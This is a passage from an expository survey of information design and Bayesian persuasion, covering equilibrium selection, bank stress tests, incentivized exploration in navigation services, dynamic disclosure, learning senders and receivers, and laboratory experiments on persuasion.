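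To reach that limit, the government must tailor its recommendation to the firm's forecast. The firm then invests in 70 cases out of 100. If the government can't see the forecast, it can get the firm to invest in at most 60. Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium*, argue that a designer may sometimes know what a receiver has read, even if it can't suppress that information. When the designer doesn't know, the theorem gives an upper bound on what it can achieve.

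With one player, changing the information structure shrinks the set of outcomes in every decision problem exactly when the new structure is more informative in Blackwell's sense. With several players, a player's information can also concern what the others know, so Bergemann and Morris need a different order, which they call individual sufficiency. Roughly, one information structure ranks above another if no player who has seen her message from the first would learn anything more about the state or the other players' messages by also seeing her message from the second.

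### Choosing information and predicting behavior

A designer can use the theorem to choose information by finding the best outcome that satisfies obedience. This problem is a linear program, as it is with a single receiver.

For example, an industry association might decide what to tell competing producers about demand. Clarke had earlier found that such firms would never want to share their information. Bergemann and Morris (2013), in *Robust Predictions in Games with Incomplete Information*, allow a wider range of information structures and find that the firms may do best with partial disclosure. In some cases, each firm should get its own noisy estimate of demand, with independent errors. Total output then follows demand, but the firms are less likely to all expand at once.

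The theorem is also useful when no one is designing the firms' information. An economist who knows the payoffs in a market, but not what information the firms have, can still rule out every outcome that isn't a Bayes correlated equilibrium. If x is 0.6 and she knows only that a firm's forecasts are right at least 75 percent of the time, she can predict that it invests in at least a third of good cases and at most 40 percent of bad ones.

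She can also infer payoffs from behavior. If a firm with no competitors invests in every good case and 70 percent of bad ones, x must be at least 0.7, whatever the firm knew.

With two firms, the data may fit more explanations. Suppose both invest in every good case and in the same 7/9 of bad ones. This fits both x = 0.6 with ε = 0.1 and x = 0.8 with ε = −0.01. The firms may be acting together because each benefits from the other's investment, or only because they read the same forecast. Bergemann and Morris conclude that in a large class of games, an economist who assumes nothing about what players know can't tell from their behavior whether one player's action makes the others more or less willing to do the same.

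### What if the firms choose a different equilibrium?

The theorem shows that an outcome can occur in some equilibrium, but a government that relies on it must also assume that the firms will play that equilibrium and not another. The need for this assumption is the main objection to using Bayes correlated equilibrium to choose information.

The problem is serious when ε = 0.1. After the government recommends that both firms invest, the state is good with probability 9/16. A firm that expects the other to invest has an expected payoff of exactly 0 from investing, while a firm that expects the other to stay out expects to lose 0.1. It is therefore also an equilibrium for neither firm to invest, and arguably a more likely one, because a firm would strictly lose by investing alone, whereas in the government's preferred equilibrium, where both invest, each firm is indifferent between investing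 and staying out.

The government can break the tie by recommending investment slightly less often, but the bad equilibrium remains. To remove it using only public messages, the government has to recommend investment in fewer than 60 percent of bad cases, so that each firm would invest even if it expected the other not to. This is no better than the government could do if ε were zero.

When ε is −0.1, a small change is enough. If, in bad cases, the government recommends investing to each firm just under half the time and never to both at once, a firm that gets the recommendation wants to invest whatever the other does. The objection matters most when players want to match each other's actions.

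#### Planning for the worst equilibrium

*On Information Design in Games*, by Mathevet, Perego and Taneva, studies a designer who expects the players to choose the equilibrium that is worst for the designer, an assumption called adversarial selection. Recommending actions is then not enough, because the designer may need several messages that all lead to the same action. The paper instead has the designer choose the players' beliefs about the state, their beliefs about one another's beliefs, and so on. It shows that the concave closure extends to this larger problem, under various assumptions about which equilibrium the players choose, and uses the method to solve an investment game with two firms.

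Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2024), in *Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games*, work out what a designer can guarantee when each player has two actions and is more willing to take the high one (here, investing) if others do. They also assume that in some state every player would take the high action regardless of what the others do. The two firms with ε = 0.1 meet these conditions, since investing alone in the good state pays 0.6.

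Applied to this example, their result lets the government get both firms to invest in any share of bad cases below 13/19, or about 68 percent, even in the worst equilibrium. It can do this by giving each firm a private number:

1. In the bad cases where the government doesn't want investment, it tells both firms that the state is bad.
2. In a small share of the good cases, it gives both firms the number 1.
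3. In all other cases, it draws a whole number at random, starting from 1. It gives that number to one firm, chosen by a coin toss, and the next number up to the other.

The government makes any particular draw in step 3 very unlikely, so a firm that sees a 1 is almost certain that the state is good, and invests. A firm that sees a 2 knows that the other firm has a 1 or a 3, with roughly equal probability. It expects the other firm to invest at least half the time, which is just enough to make investing worthwhile. A firm that sees a 3 can work this out, so it invests too, and the same reasoning applies to every higher number.

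The limit is 13/19 because each firm is equally likely to have the lower or the higher number. If a firm counts only on firms with lower numbers to invest, it expects 0.6 plus half of 0.1, or 0.65, in the good state and −0.95 in the bad state. It is willing to invest as long as the share of bad cases is below 0.65/0.95 = 13/19.

Morris and colleagues call the general condition sequential obedience. The designer must be able to order the players, possibly at random, so that each player strictly prefers the high action even if she expects only the players before her to take it. If a rule satisfies both this condition and ordinary obedience, the designer can usually guarantee its outcome.

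| What the government assumes when ε = 0.1 | Share of bad cases in which both firms invest |
|---|---|
| The firms play the equilibrium it prefers | 7/9 (78%) |
| They play the worst one, and it can send private messages | Just under 13/19 (68%) |
| They play the worst one, and it can send only public messages | Just under 3/5 (60%) |

Public messages are best for this government if it can choose the equilibrium, but it needs private ones to guarantee as much investment as possible. Even with private numbers, the firms still act together. Morris and colleagues show that having the firms act together can remain optimal even when the firms are different. In their example, one firm has a cost of 7 and the other 8. A designer who can choose the equilibrium gets the first firm to always invest and the second to invest 90 percent of the time. A designer who expects the worst equilibrium should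 have both firms invest together, in every good case and almost half of the bad ones.

The guarantee depends on the firms reasoning through many steps. A firm that sees the number 50 invests only because of what firms that see the 49 lower numbers would do, and this chain of reasoning gets longer as the government gets closer to 13/19. A note by Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2022) gives a more natural method for games with very many identical players, based on a standard model in which each player gets her own slightly noisy reading of the state.

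Expecting the worst equilibrium may also be too pessimistic. Ebert, Kadane and colleagues, in *Information Design in Coordination Games with Risk Dominant Equilibrium Selection*, assume that players will follow the designer if the equilibrium it wants is risk dominant. In a symmetric game like this one, both firms investing is risk dominant if each would invest when it thought the other was equally likely to invest or stay out. Under this assumption, a public message can get both firms to invest in 13/19 of bad cases, without private numbers.

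The gap between the best and worst equilibria can disappear when players act over time. *Informational Puts* (2024) finds that a designer who can keep releasing information can make its preferred outcome the only equilibrium. The further information limits how much a player risks by relying on what others will do later.

### Bank stress tests

A bank regulator faces a similar problem when deciding what to reveal about a bank's health. Bergemann and Morris give a version of the investment example in which a depositor chooses whether to leave her money in a bank that is equally likely to be solvent or insolvent. Staying pays 0.6 if the bank is solvent and −1 if it isn't, and withdrawing pays 0. With no information, she withdraws.

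If the regulator only wants to prevent withdrawals, the best stress test passes every solvent bank and 60 percent of insolvent ones. Depositors then withdraw from 20 of 100 banks, compared with 50 if the test were fully accurate.

Now suppose a bank has two large depositors, and each gains an extra 0.1 if both stay. If the regulator can count on them to stay whenever doing so is an equilibrium, it can pass 7/9 of insolvent banks. But as in a bank run, each depositor might withdraw because she expects the other to, even after the bank passes. To rule this out with a public result, the regulator has to pass fewer than 60 percent of insolvent banks. The test has to be tough enough that a depositor who sees a pass will stay even if she expects the other to leave.

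Inostroza and Pavan (2025), in *Adversarial coordination and public information design*, study this problem with many investors who also have private information. The policymaker judges each disclosure policy by its worst equilibrium. The best policy leads all the investors to take the same action, so none of them has to guess what the others will do, though they can still disagree about how healthy the bank is.

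An earlier version of the paper, *Persuasion in Global Games with Application to Stress Testing*, gives conditions under which a pass-fail test is best. It also finds that the best test may fail some banks healthier than ones it passes. In Morris and colleagues' model, this can happen when the designer cares more about some states than others. For example, a regulator with room to pass only a few more weak banks might pass a large bank whose collapse would do great damage instead of a slightly healthier small one.

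Real stress tests differ from these models. In 2009, US regulators published projected losses and capital shortfalls for each of the largest banks, partly to make investors more willing to fund them, so investors learned much more than whether a bank had passed. The Federal Reserve also uses its annual test to set how much capital banks must hold, so the test can make a bank safer as well as provide information about it. These differences matter when interpreting results like those of June 2026, when the largest banks all passed, according to Law360's *Big Banks Clear Fed Stress Tests Amid Capital Rule Overhaul*. Investors would learn nothing from such a result if they saw only a pass or fail and had expected every bank to pass.

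The Federal Reserve is also making the test more open. Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, reports that the Fed will ask for public comment on its scenarios and models every year and average the results over two years. This should help investors interpret the results and make it harder for the regulator to quietly favor a weak bank. But the banks can study the models too, and may choose assets that do well in the test without being safer. The investment example doesn't include this effect, because its firms can't change the state.

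## A recommendation service whose users and designer both learn

A navigation service learns how long a road takes only when someone drives along it, whereas the sender in the cases so far could find out whatever it wanted about the state. Each driver wants the route that looks best now, but the service wants some drivers to test the other route for the benefit of later ones. Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014), in *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"*, show how the service can get drivers to do this just by choosing what to tell each of them. They cite the app Waze, whose president said that it sometimes recommends a route precisely because it has no information about that route.

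Their numerical example can be recast as a choice between two routes. Route A gets a driver to work between 1 minute late and 5 minutes early, and route B between 5 minutes late and 5 minutes early, with every time in each range equally likely. A route takes the same time for everyone, but nobody knows that time until someone tries the route. Drivers choose one after another. Each knows her place in line and the service's rule, but only the service sees earlier results.

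The first driver takes A, which is 2 minutes early on average, while B is exactly on time. If the service publishes her result, the second driver tries B only if A was late, which happens one time in six. If A was not late, the second driver takes A, and so does everyone after her.

Suppose the service instead keeps the result to itself and recommends B to the second driver whenever A was at most 1 minute early. When she gets this recommendation, she knows A is between 1 minute late and 1 minute early. A's average is then zero, the same as B's, so she is willing to try B. The service now tests B in a third of cases instead of a sixth.

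The third driver will accept more exploration because the service may have good news for her. Out of 600 cases, the second driver has tried B in 200, and in 100 of those it was faster than A, by 2.53 minutes on average. If the service recommended B to the third driver only in those 100 cases, she would gain 253 minutes in total. The service can spend this gain by also recommending B when A was between 1 and 2.46 minutes early. That adds 146 cases, in which she gives up 1.73 minutes on average, or 253 in total. She can't tell a test from good news, so she is just willing to follow. (The paper prints a limit of 3.23 minutes, but its calculation weights the good news as if B were faster in all 200 cases.)

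| Driver | Tests B if A was this many minutes early | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 1 or less | 33% |
| 3rd | 1 to 2.46 | 24% |
| 4th | 2.46 to 3.57 | 18% |
| 5th | 3.57 to 4.45 | 15% |
| 6th | More than 4.45 | 9% |

From the seventh driver on, everyone gets the faster route and arrives 2.6 minutes early on average. Later drivers would average 2.25 minutes early if results were published, and 2 minutes early if they had no information.

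In general, driver t follows a recommendation to take B if

E[R_B − R_A; B already tested and better] ≥ E[R_A − μ_B; t is the first to test B],

where R_A and R_B are the payoffs from the two routes, μ_B is B's average payoff, and each expectation counts only the cases named after the semicolon. Kremer and colleagues prove that the best policy always starts with the lowest results for A, as in the table. Those tests cost a driver least, and they are the most likely to produce good news that will persuade later drivers.

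A service with few users should test less. If A is 4 minutes early, testing B delays a driver by 4 minutes on average and saves each later driver only 0.05 minutes, so the test is worthwhile only if at least 80 more drivers are coming. But the number of drivers who have to explore stays bounded however many arrive, so the average loss per driver, compared with a service that could give orders, shrinks in proportion to 1/T for T drivers.

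The method works only if there is some chance that A turns out worse than B's average. If A were always at least 1 minute early, every driver would know that everyone before her had taken A, and no recommendation could persuade her to try B.

It also becomes easier if drivers don't know their place in line. A driver who knows only that she is driving during rush hour is more likely to be receiving good news than to be the one testing. If drivers knew nothing about their position, the service could do as well as if it gave orders. Kremer and colleagues point out that drivers would then have a reason to try to find out their position.

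### Regret, and hiding a little exploration in good advice

Without the incentives, the service's problem is what computer scientists call the multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines. They measure success by regret, the total payoff from always choosing the best option minus the total payoff actually earned. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, the average loss per round goes to zero. This doesn't happen if the service publishes every result, because drivers in the example would keep losing 0.35 minutes each indefinitely.

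When results are noisy, one trial of each option no longer settles which is better. Slivkins (2024), in *Exploration and Persuasion*, gives a general technique for this case. With a small probability ε, the service recommends whatever it wants to test, and otherwise it recommends the option that looks best given everything it knows. With payoffs between 0 and 1, users follow the recommendation if

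ε < ⅓ E[max(G, 0)],

where G is how much better the second option looks to the service than the first. The service can run any ordinary bandit algorithm inside the exploring rounds. The best such algorithms have regret that grows like √T.

This generality slows exploration. For the second driver in the route example, the condition allows a test of B in fewer than 1 case in 360, while the best policy tests it in 120 of every 360.

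Both methods assume that the service knows everything its users know. A driver who has heard a traffic report may refuse a recommendation that an uninformed driver would accept. Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro (2026), in *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information*, consider two options. The first is worth between 0 and 1, and the second is worth 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. Each user has an even chance of privately knowing all past results. If the first option is worth 0.7, an informed user will never test the second. A service that makes only recommendations everyone would follow therefore never gets the second option tested, and its regret grows in proportion to T.

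Chakarov and colleagues show that the service can still succeed in this example by sending messages other than recommendations, as long as users avoid options that are clearly worse given what they know. Users don't all have to respond the same way. But they construct cases with outside information in which no policy works, and one in which a policy stops working once users accept options that are merely close to the best.

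### A worker waiting for an email

So far the state has stayed the same while the service learned about it. *Beeps* (Ely, 2017) studies a sender who watches the state change. Emails reach a worker at random, on average once an hour. She stops working to check her email once she thinks there is at least a 50% chance that one has arrived. Her manager can see her inbox and controls when her computer beeps, and he wants her to keep working for as long as possible.

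With no beeps, the worker increasingly suspects that an email has arrived, and she stops working after 42 minutes. If the computer beeps as soon as an email arrives, she knows from the silence that none has come, so she works until the first one arrives, after 60 minutes on average.

The manager does better by setting the computer to beep 42 minutes after the first email arrives. The worker would work for the first 42 minutes without any news, so a beep during that time could only interrupt her. After that, if she has heard no beep, she knows that no email had arrived as of 42 minutes ago. The chance that one has arrived since then is one half, so she is just willing to continue. She works for 42 + 60 = 102 minutes on average.

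| Rule for beeping | Average time worked |
|---|---|
| Never | 42 minutes |
| At once, for every email | 60 minutes |
| At once, for a random four in five emails | 70 minutes |
| 42 minutes after the first email | 102 minutes |

If emails arrive at rate λ and the worker stops at probability p\*, the delay is −ln(1 − p\*)/λ, and the average working time is that delay plus 1/λ. Ely proves that the delayed beep is the best of all possible policies by extending the concave closure to a moving belief. If V(μ) is the manager's future payoff when the worker's belief is μ, r is his discount rate and u(μ) is his payoff at that moment, then

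rV = cav[u + V′ · dμ/dt],

where "cav" stands for the concave closure and dμ/dt is how fast the belief drifts when there is no news. At each moment the manager splits the worker's belief as the prosecutor splits the judge's, but he also takes account of where the belief will drift next. Once the worker reaches one half, each moment either leaves her there or makes her certain. Like the judge, she gains nothing from the information, because she is indifferent whenever she keeps working past the 42-minute mark.

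Delay depends heavily on the manager's commitment to report an email, because when the time comes, the manager would rather say nothing. A worker who suspected this would stop at 42 minutes.

In *Engagement Maximization*, Hébert and Zhong (2026) find a case in which the sender doesn't need to make promises about the future. A platform wants to hold the attention of a user who has a limited capacity to process information and can leave at any time. Its best strategy is to send rare but highly informative messages, so that she stays as uncertain as she was at the start until a decisive one arrives. In *Persuasion and Optimal Stopping*, Koh, Sanguanmoo and Zhong (2024) study the more general problem of influencing both when someone stops and what she does then. If the sender can commit to what it will reveal later, the problem reduces to choosing a joint distribution of stopping times and beliefs.

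### A sender who doesn't know the receiver

Kamenica and Gentzkow's sender knows the prior and the receiver's payoffs, but a real service may know the distribution of states only through past data. With one receiver, Dughmi and Xu's method of solving the linear program on a random sample of states is often enough. It works because the sender inserts the true state into the sample at a random position. Every state in the sample is then equally likely to be the true one from the receiver's perspective, so the recommendation is close to obedient. The sample needed grows only polynomially with the number of actions and the accuracy required. Dughmi and Xu also proved that a sender who can only sample can't avoid the method's small loss in obedience and payoff.

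For actions whose payoffs are independent draws from one known distribution, their efficient algorithm uses a theorem from auction theory. A simpler scheme for the same case achieves at least 63 percent of the best payoff.

The problem is harder when the sender doesn't know the receiver's payoffs. In *Online Bayesian Persuasion* (2020), Castiglioni, Celli and colleagues study a sender who meets a new receiver each round. Each receiver belongs to one of several known types, but the sender doesn't know which, and an adversary may choose the order of the types. They measure the sender's regret against the single information structure that would have done best over all the rounds.

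Suppose 30 percent of a seller's products are good. Easy customers buy if a product is at least 50 percent likely to be good, and strict customers buy only if it is at least 75 percent likely. The seller can aim at the easy customers and persuade them 60 percent of the time, or aim at everyone and succeed 40 percent of the time. If 450 of 900 customers are strict, the first plan sells 270 products and the second sells 360. A seller who does not know the mix in advance and sells 330 has a regret of 30, the shortfall from the second plan.

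Castiglioni and colleagues give a method whose regret grows like √T if the sender learns each receiver's type afterward, and like T^(4/5) if the sender sees only the receiver's action. Ignoring constants, the average loss per round after a million rounds is 0.001 in the first case and 0.06 in the second. Bernasconi and others later reduced the second rate to √T. But Castiglioni and colleagues also show that when there are many types, under standard assumptions, no algorithm that runs quickly in every round can guarantee vanishing regret, or even get within a constant factor of the benchmark.

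#### Customers who also read reviews

In *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (Vurankaya and Topcu, 2026), the sender knows the receivers' payoffs but not what else they have read. For example, a shop's customers all use the same review site, and the shop sees only whether they buy.

Suppose the site's reviews are right three times in four, and customers buy if a product is at least 50 percent likely to be good. A customer then buys if the shop's message alone would make her at least 25 percent sure the product is good after a good review, or at least 75 percent sure after a bad one. As the shop moves its messages from weak to strong, sales of good products jump from 0 to 75 percent at the first threshold and to 100 percent at the second. Sales of bad products jump to 25 percent and then to 100. The shop can infer the site's accuracy from the positions and sizes of these jumps.

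The same idea works with many states. The receiver's outside information can divide the possible beliefs into exponentially many regions, but a suitable line has at most one jump for each private message. The shop can find these jumps by repeated halving and then commit to one information structure. Its regret grows like T^(3/4), which is an average loss of about 0.03 per round after a million rounds, ignoring constants. The method requires that there be only two actions and that the outside source never change, and calculating the final structure takes exponentially long. The result shows that the shop can learn enough from sales, but not yet that it can do so with little computation.

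### A receiver who doesn't know the information structure

A user of a recommendation service rarely sees the rule behind its advice, and the service may follow that rule only some of the time. In *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment*, Zhang and Li (2026) suppose that a trusted third party first shows the user a sample of past recommendations and what turned out to be true in each case.

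The user doesn't need to work out the rule or how often it binds. In the earlier example, a school gives top grades to all 30 strong students and 30 weak ones. All 30 weak students may have got theirs under the policy, or 16 may have got theirs that way and the other 14 because the school ignored it. Either way, an employer needs to know only that half of the students with top grades are strong. She can learn that share from the sample, but she usually can't tell from it which explanation is right.

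Zhang and Li prove that if following the advice is optimal given the sample, it is an exact equilibrium for the user to follow it and the sender to keep its installed plan. If the sample fails this test, the service is switched off. At exactly one half, no finite sample would show whether following the advice is optimal, so following has to be better for the user by some margin.

The result assumes that the sender can't influence the sample and that the service behaves the same way afterward. It doesn't address whether the sender would have chosen this plan in the first place. A company that knew which of its recommendations the certifier would record would have a strong incentive to be more honest in those.

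#### Learning by trial and error

A receiver without a certified sample can still learn from experience. In *Persuading a Learning Agent* (2024), Lin and Chen consider a receiver who doesn't know the information structure and tracks how well each action has done after each message. The sender makes no commitment.

The sender can still get almost the payoff he would get with commitment by using the same information structure every round. Suppose he changes the best structure slightly, so that the action he wants is better for the receiver by a margin δ. Each time she takes another action, she loses at least δ, so if her total regret over T rounds is R, she can do this at most R/δ times. The margin lowers his average payoff per round by order δ, and her mistakes lower it by order R/(Tδ). The total loss is smallest when δ is about √(R/T). The loss is then also of order √(R/T), so it goes to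 zero if the receiver's average regret does.

Sometimes the designer can get more than the standard value by changing what a message means after the receiver has learned to trust it. For example, suppose a school has 2,100 students, of whom 30 percent are strong. An employer gains 1 from a strong student in a junior job and loses 1 from a weak one. In a senior job, she gains 2 from a strong student and loses 4 from a weak one. She therefore offers a junior job when a student is at least 50 percent likely to be strong, and a senior job when the probability is at least 75 percent. The school values a senior placement at 1 and a junior one at 0.5. With commitment, its best policy is to give top grades to every strong student and one in seven weak students. All 840 of them get senior jobs, for a total value of 840 to the school.

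Now suppose the employer responds to each top grade in whichever way has worked best so far, and later learns how able every student was. The school grades the first 1,200 students honestly and gives every later student a top grade.

| Students | Top grades | Job offered with a top grade | Value to the school | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 1,200 | 360 | Senior | 360 | 720 |
| Next 200 | 200 | Senior | 200 | −440 |
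| Last 700 | 700 | Junior | 350 | −280 |
| Total | 1,260 | | 910 | 0 |

The school gets 910 instead of 840. The employer has no regret in the ordinary sense, because no single response to top grades would have earned her more than zero. But she would have earned 280 more if she had rejected every student she offered a junior job. Computer scientists call this loss "swap regret" because it is measured against a rule that swaps one of her actions for another.

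Lin and Chen prove that a sender can't do much better than the standard value against a receiver whose average swap regret goes to zero. The sender sometimes can do much better against some common learning rules that respond to average past payoffs. The number of actions matters because, with only two, avoiding ordinary regret is enough to avoid swap regret too. If the school's employer offered only junior jobs, for example, the same trick would place 1,260 students, exactly the 60 percent that the school could place with commitment.

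### When each action changes the next decision

A driver's first turn determines which roads she can take next. Economists and computer scientists model such problems as Markov decision processes, in which each action affects both the current payoff and how likely each next situation is. The sender must therefore consider both whether the receiver will follow a recommendation and what situation she will face afterward.

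Gan, Majumdar and colleagues show in *Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Decision-Making* (2022) that the sender can compute the best policy efficiently if the receiver cares only about her immediate payoff. If she also looks ahead, even approximating the best policy is NP-hard. The sender can then use future information as a reward. For example, a driver might accept a 1-minute detour today if the service would otherwise withhold advice that will save her 2 minutes tomorrow. A sender who can threaten to stop giving advice can efficiently compute a strategy that does as well as if the receiver planned ahead but ignored the value of future messages.

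*Sequential Information Design* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studies a sender who must learn how the process works while advising a series of short-sighted receivers. Its algorithm uses optimistic estimates of the sender's payoffs, so that it tries unfamiliar actions, and pessimistic estimates of obedience, so that receivers still follow the advice when the estimates are slightly wrong. Its regret grows like √T.

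When the sender and receiver are both reinforcement learning programs, each adjusting its behavior to earn more reward, neither starts with a model of the other. *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2023) addresses two resulting difficulties. A message affects the sender's reward only through what the receiver does, so the training method accounts for that effect explicitly. The receiver can also learn to ignore messages, so the method includes obedience as a constraint.

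One of their tasks is a recommendation letter, which has the same structure as the school's problem. The other takes place on a grid, where the receiver moves around but only the sender can see the goals. With the two additions, the sender learned to send messages that the receiver was willing to use. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) applies reinforcement learning to senders that are language models.

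Nothing in this training forces the sender to stick to its strategy. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, argue that two programs that interact for long enough learn each other's strategies, which resembles commitment. The resemblance can fail, as in the example of the school that changed its grading after 1,200 students. A receiver that knows only the sender's past behavior can still be exploited if the sender learns faster.

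## Laboratory experiments on persuasion and belief updating

The prosecutor gets 60 convictions out of 100 only if the judge calculates probabilities correctly and convicts when she is indifferent. He also has to realize that a slanted investigation serves him better than an honest one. Economists have tested these assumptions by paying people to play the game.

Fréchette and colleagues ran one of the broadest of these experiments, with 384 undergraduates at New York University. A computer draws one ball from an urn that contains one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver guesses the color and earns $2 if she is right. The sender earns $2 whenever she guesses red. The prior probability of red is therefore 1/3, and the receiver should guess red only if she thinks its probability is at least 1/2. Each round has three stages:

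1. The sender announces a plan. For each color, he sets the chances of sending the message "red", the message "blue" or a blank.
2. The sender learns the color of the ball and can secretly change the chances for that color.
3. The receiver sees the announced plan and a message, and makes her guess. The message comes from the announced plan with probability ρ and from the secret revision otherwise.

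The experiment had six versions. The plan was binding 20, 80 or 100 percent of the time, and at 100 percent there was no revision stage. At each level, one version let the sender send any message about any ball. In the other, messages were verifiable, so the sender could leave a message blank but could not misstate the ball's color. Each student took part in one version and kept one role for 25 paid rounds, with a randomly chosen partner in each round. The results below come from the last ten rounds.

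### What senders should do, and what they did

If messages are unverifiable and the plan always binds, the sender should do what the prosecutor does and send "red" for every red ball and half of the blue ones. If the plan binds 80 percent of the time, he will send "red" whenever he gets to revise, so his plan should call only 3/8 of blue balls red. Half of the blue balls are still called red overall. If the plan binds only 20 percent of the time, the receiver should guess blue whatever the message.

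With verifiable messages, a sender whose plan always binds should leave the message blank for every red ball and half of the blue ones, and reveal that the rest are blue. He withholds the good news about red balls so that the receiver won't take a blank to mean blue. If the plan binds 80 percent of the time, he will reveal a red ball whenever he can revise the plan. A blank is then stronger evidence of a blue ball, so the plan can leave the message blank for only a quarter of the blue balls. At 20 percent, the usual unravelling occurs and the receiver learns the color.

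To measure how much a sender reveals, Fréchette and colleagues compute the correlation between the ball's color and the guess a perfect Bayesian would make after seeing the sender's messages. A correlation of 0 means the messages are useless to the Bayesian, and 1 means they reveal the color.

| How often the plan binds | Verifiable: predicted | Verifiable: observed | Unverifiable: predicted | Unverifiable: observed |
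|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

More commitment led senders to reveal more when they could lie and less when they could only stay silent, which are the directions the theory predicts. The same senders also changed their behavior between stages as predicted. When the plan was binding 80 percent of the time and messages were unverifiable, the correlation was 0.43 for the announced plans and 0.02 for the revisions. With verifiable messages, it rose from 0.83 for the plans to 0.99 for the revisions. Receivers mostly disregarded a plan that was unlikely to bind and responded strongly to one that always did.

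When the plan always binds, verifiability should in theory make no difference, because the sender can use a blank to do whatever the message "red" would have done. But in the experiment, the correlation was more than twice as high with verifiable messages.

Much of this gap seems to come from senders who did not use their ability to commit, which Fréchette and colleagues call commitment blindness. With unverifiable messages and a plan that was binding 80 percent of the time, about 30 percent of the senders' strategies were to send "red" for every ball in both the plan and the revision. A Bayesian receiver learns nothing from this and guesses blue, so the sender earns nothing. With verifiable messages, 33 percent of the strategies were to reveal red balls and leave blue ones blank at both stages, which lets the receiver infer the color of every ball. Only 46 percent of strategies in the unverifiable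 version and 23 percent in the verifiable one were close to the theoretical optimum.

A dislike of lying could not produce the same gap, because honest senders would reveal more than predicted in both versions. The experiment doesn't show why some senders did not respond to commitment. They may have misunderstood it, misjudged the receivers, or made their plans match what they expected to do later.

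If schools behave like these students, an employer would learn much more from a school that can't misreport, even when the school can commit to a grading policy.

Receivers make their own mistakes when there is no commitment. According to *Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese, 2025), senders in experiments on verifiable disclosure often withhold bad news, and receivers remain too optimistic about what they haven't been shown. In cheap-talk experiments, senders tend to reveal more than the theory predicts, and receivers trust them too much. *Persuasion Bias in Science* tests a related game in which a researcher can choose a favorable sample before asking an evaluator for approval. In theory, being able to manipulate the sample sometimes hurts the researcher because it makes the evaluator more suspicious, but in the laboratory it always helped.

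### Do receivers follow a message that leaves them indifferent?

Nguyen (2017), in *Bayesian Persuasion: Evidence from the Laboratory*, tested a version of the prosecutor's problem at the University of Arizona. The sender puts two red cards and three blue cards into red or blue envelopes, one card in each. A computer picks an envelope. The receiver sees how the sender arranged the cards and the color of the chosen envelope, and guesses the color of the card inside.

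If the receiver always guessed red at even odds, the sender would do best by putting both red cards and two blue ones into red envelopes, winning 80 percent of the time. But Lu (2017), discussing the experiment, reports that receivers facing even odds guessed red only about 60 percent of the time. At that rate the plan wins 48 percent of the time. The sender does better by putting only one blue card in with the red ones. A red envelope then contains a red card two times in three, and if the receiver guesses the more likely color, the sender wins 60 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent if he sorted the cards honestly.

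Receivers acted as the theory predicts in 91 percent of rounds. Senders took longer to learn. In pilot sessions with six possible strategies and 16 paid rounds, senders' choices looked random. The main sessions had 84 students, four strategies and 80 paid rounds, and senders could see how much each strategy had earned on average. The share of senders choosing the best strategy rose from about a third to about 70 percent. According to Lu, roughly half of the senders settled on the best strategy, a quarter settled on another, and a quarter never settled.

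In a supplement to their paper, Fréchette and colleagues (2022) report a simpler version of their experiment with 70 students, a plan that always binds and no blank message. The receivers were much less predictable than Nguyen's. They guessed red only 57 percent of the time when the evidence made red at least as likely as blue, and 11 percent of the time when it favored blue. They also paid attention to the literal wording. When the evidence favored red, they guessed red 62 percent of the time if the message was "red", but 38 percent if it was "blue", which a few plans used for red balls. Nguyen's receivers probably did better because they could count the cards, while these students had to combine percentages.

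Most individual receivers were still fairly consistent. For 89 percent of receivers, a single personal threshold accounts for more than four fifths of their guesses. About a quarter had thresholds within 5 percentage points of what a Bayesian's choices would have given. Others were sceptical and wanted more evidence than they needed, or gullible and accepted less. Because thresholds differ, the share of receivers who guess red rises gradually as the evidence for red gets stronger, whereas the theory predicts a jump from 0 to 1 at even odds.

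The sender's best plan changes when receivers respond gradually. From the receivers' actual behavior, Fréchette and colleagues estimate that the most profitable plan has a correlation of 0.60 when messages are unverifiable and 0.75 when they are verifiable, compared with 0.50 in theory. The persuasive message should then leave a Bayesian receiver about 57 or 71 percent sure, respectively, that the ball is red, when 50 percent should have been enough. To do this, the sender has to identify 63 or 79 percent of the blue balls as blue.

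Lipnowski and colleagues showed that, in theory, revealing slightly more is usually enough to break a tie. With these receivers, the sender needs to reveal much more. A slanted plan still earns the sender the most, followed by full honesty and then by saying nothing useful.

Senders also underreact when receivers are harder to persuade. In another version with 72 students, receivers earned $2 for correctly guessing blue but only 67 cents for correctly guessing red, so they should have guessed red only when they were at least 75 percent sure. Fréchette and colleagues measure information by how much higher a Bayesian's average posterior that the ball is red would be when it is red than when it is blue. This difference rose from 0.30 to 0.42, about a third of the predicted increase from 0.25 to 0.63.

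#### Resentment and money

A receiver might understand the odds and still refuse to follow a sender who has told her very little. In a 2018 experiment by Au and Li, senders chose the receiver's posterior directly, so she didn't have to calculate it. Receivers still responded less than the theory predicts. According to Wu and Ye's *Competition in Persuasion* (2021), Au and Li attribute this to reciprocity, in which receivers see a sender who provides little information as unkind and punish him by ignoring his suggestions.

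Eliaz and Eilat (2025), in *Lost in Persuasion*, work out how a sender should persuade two kinds of receiver. One is more likely to disregard a less accurate message, and the other's preferences turn against the sender as accuracy falls. In both cases, the sender can no longer find his best plan by considering only recommended actions, because the receiver's response depends on the whole information structure and not just on her posterior.

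Receivers who are nearly indifferent are also reluctant when senders offer money instead of information. Aristidou, Coricelli and Vostroknutov (2019), in *Incentives or Persuasion?*, compared senders who could inform a receiver with senders who could pay her. The senders who used information did better, and receivers seemed to demand more when the offer was money. The experiment was very simple and built part of the optimal strategy into the senders' task, so it is weak evidence about whether people would find that strategy on their own.

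### Two senders with opposite aims

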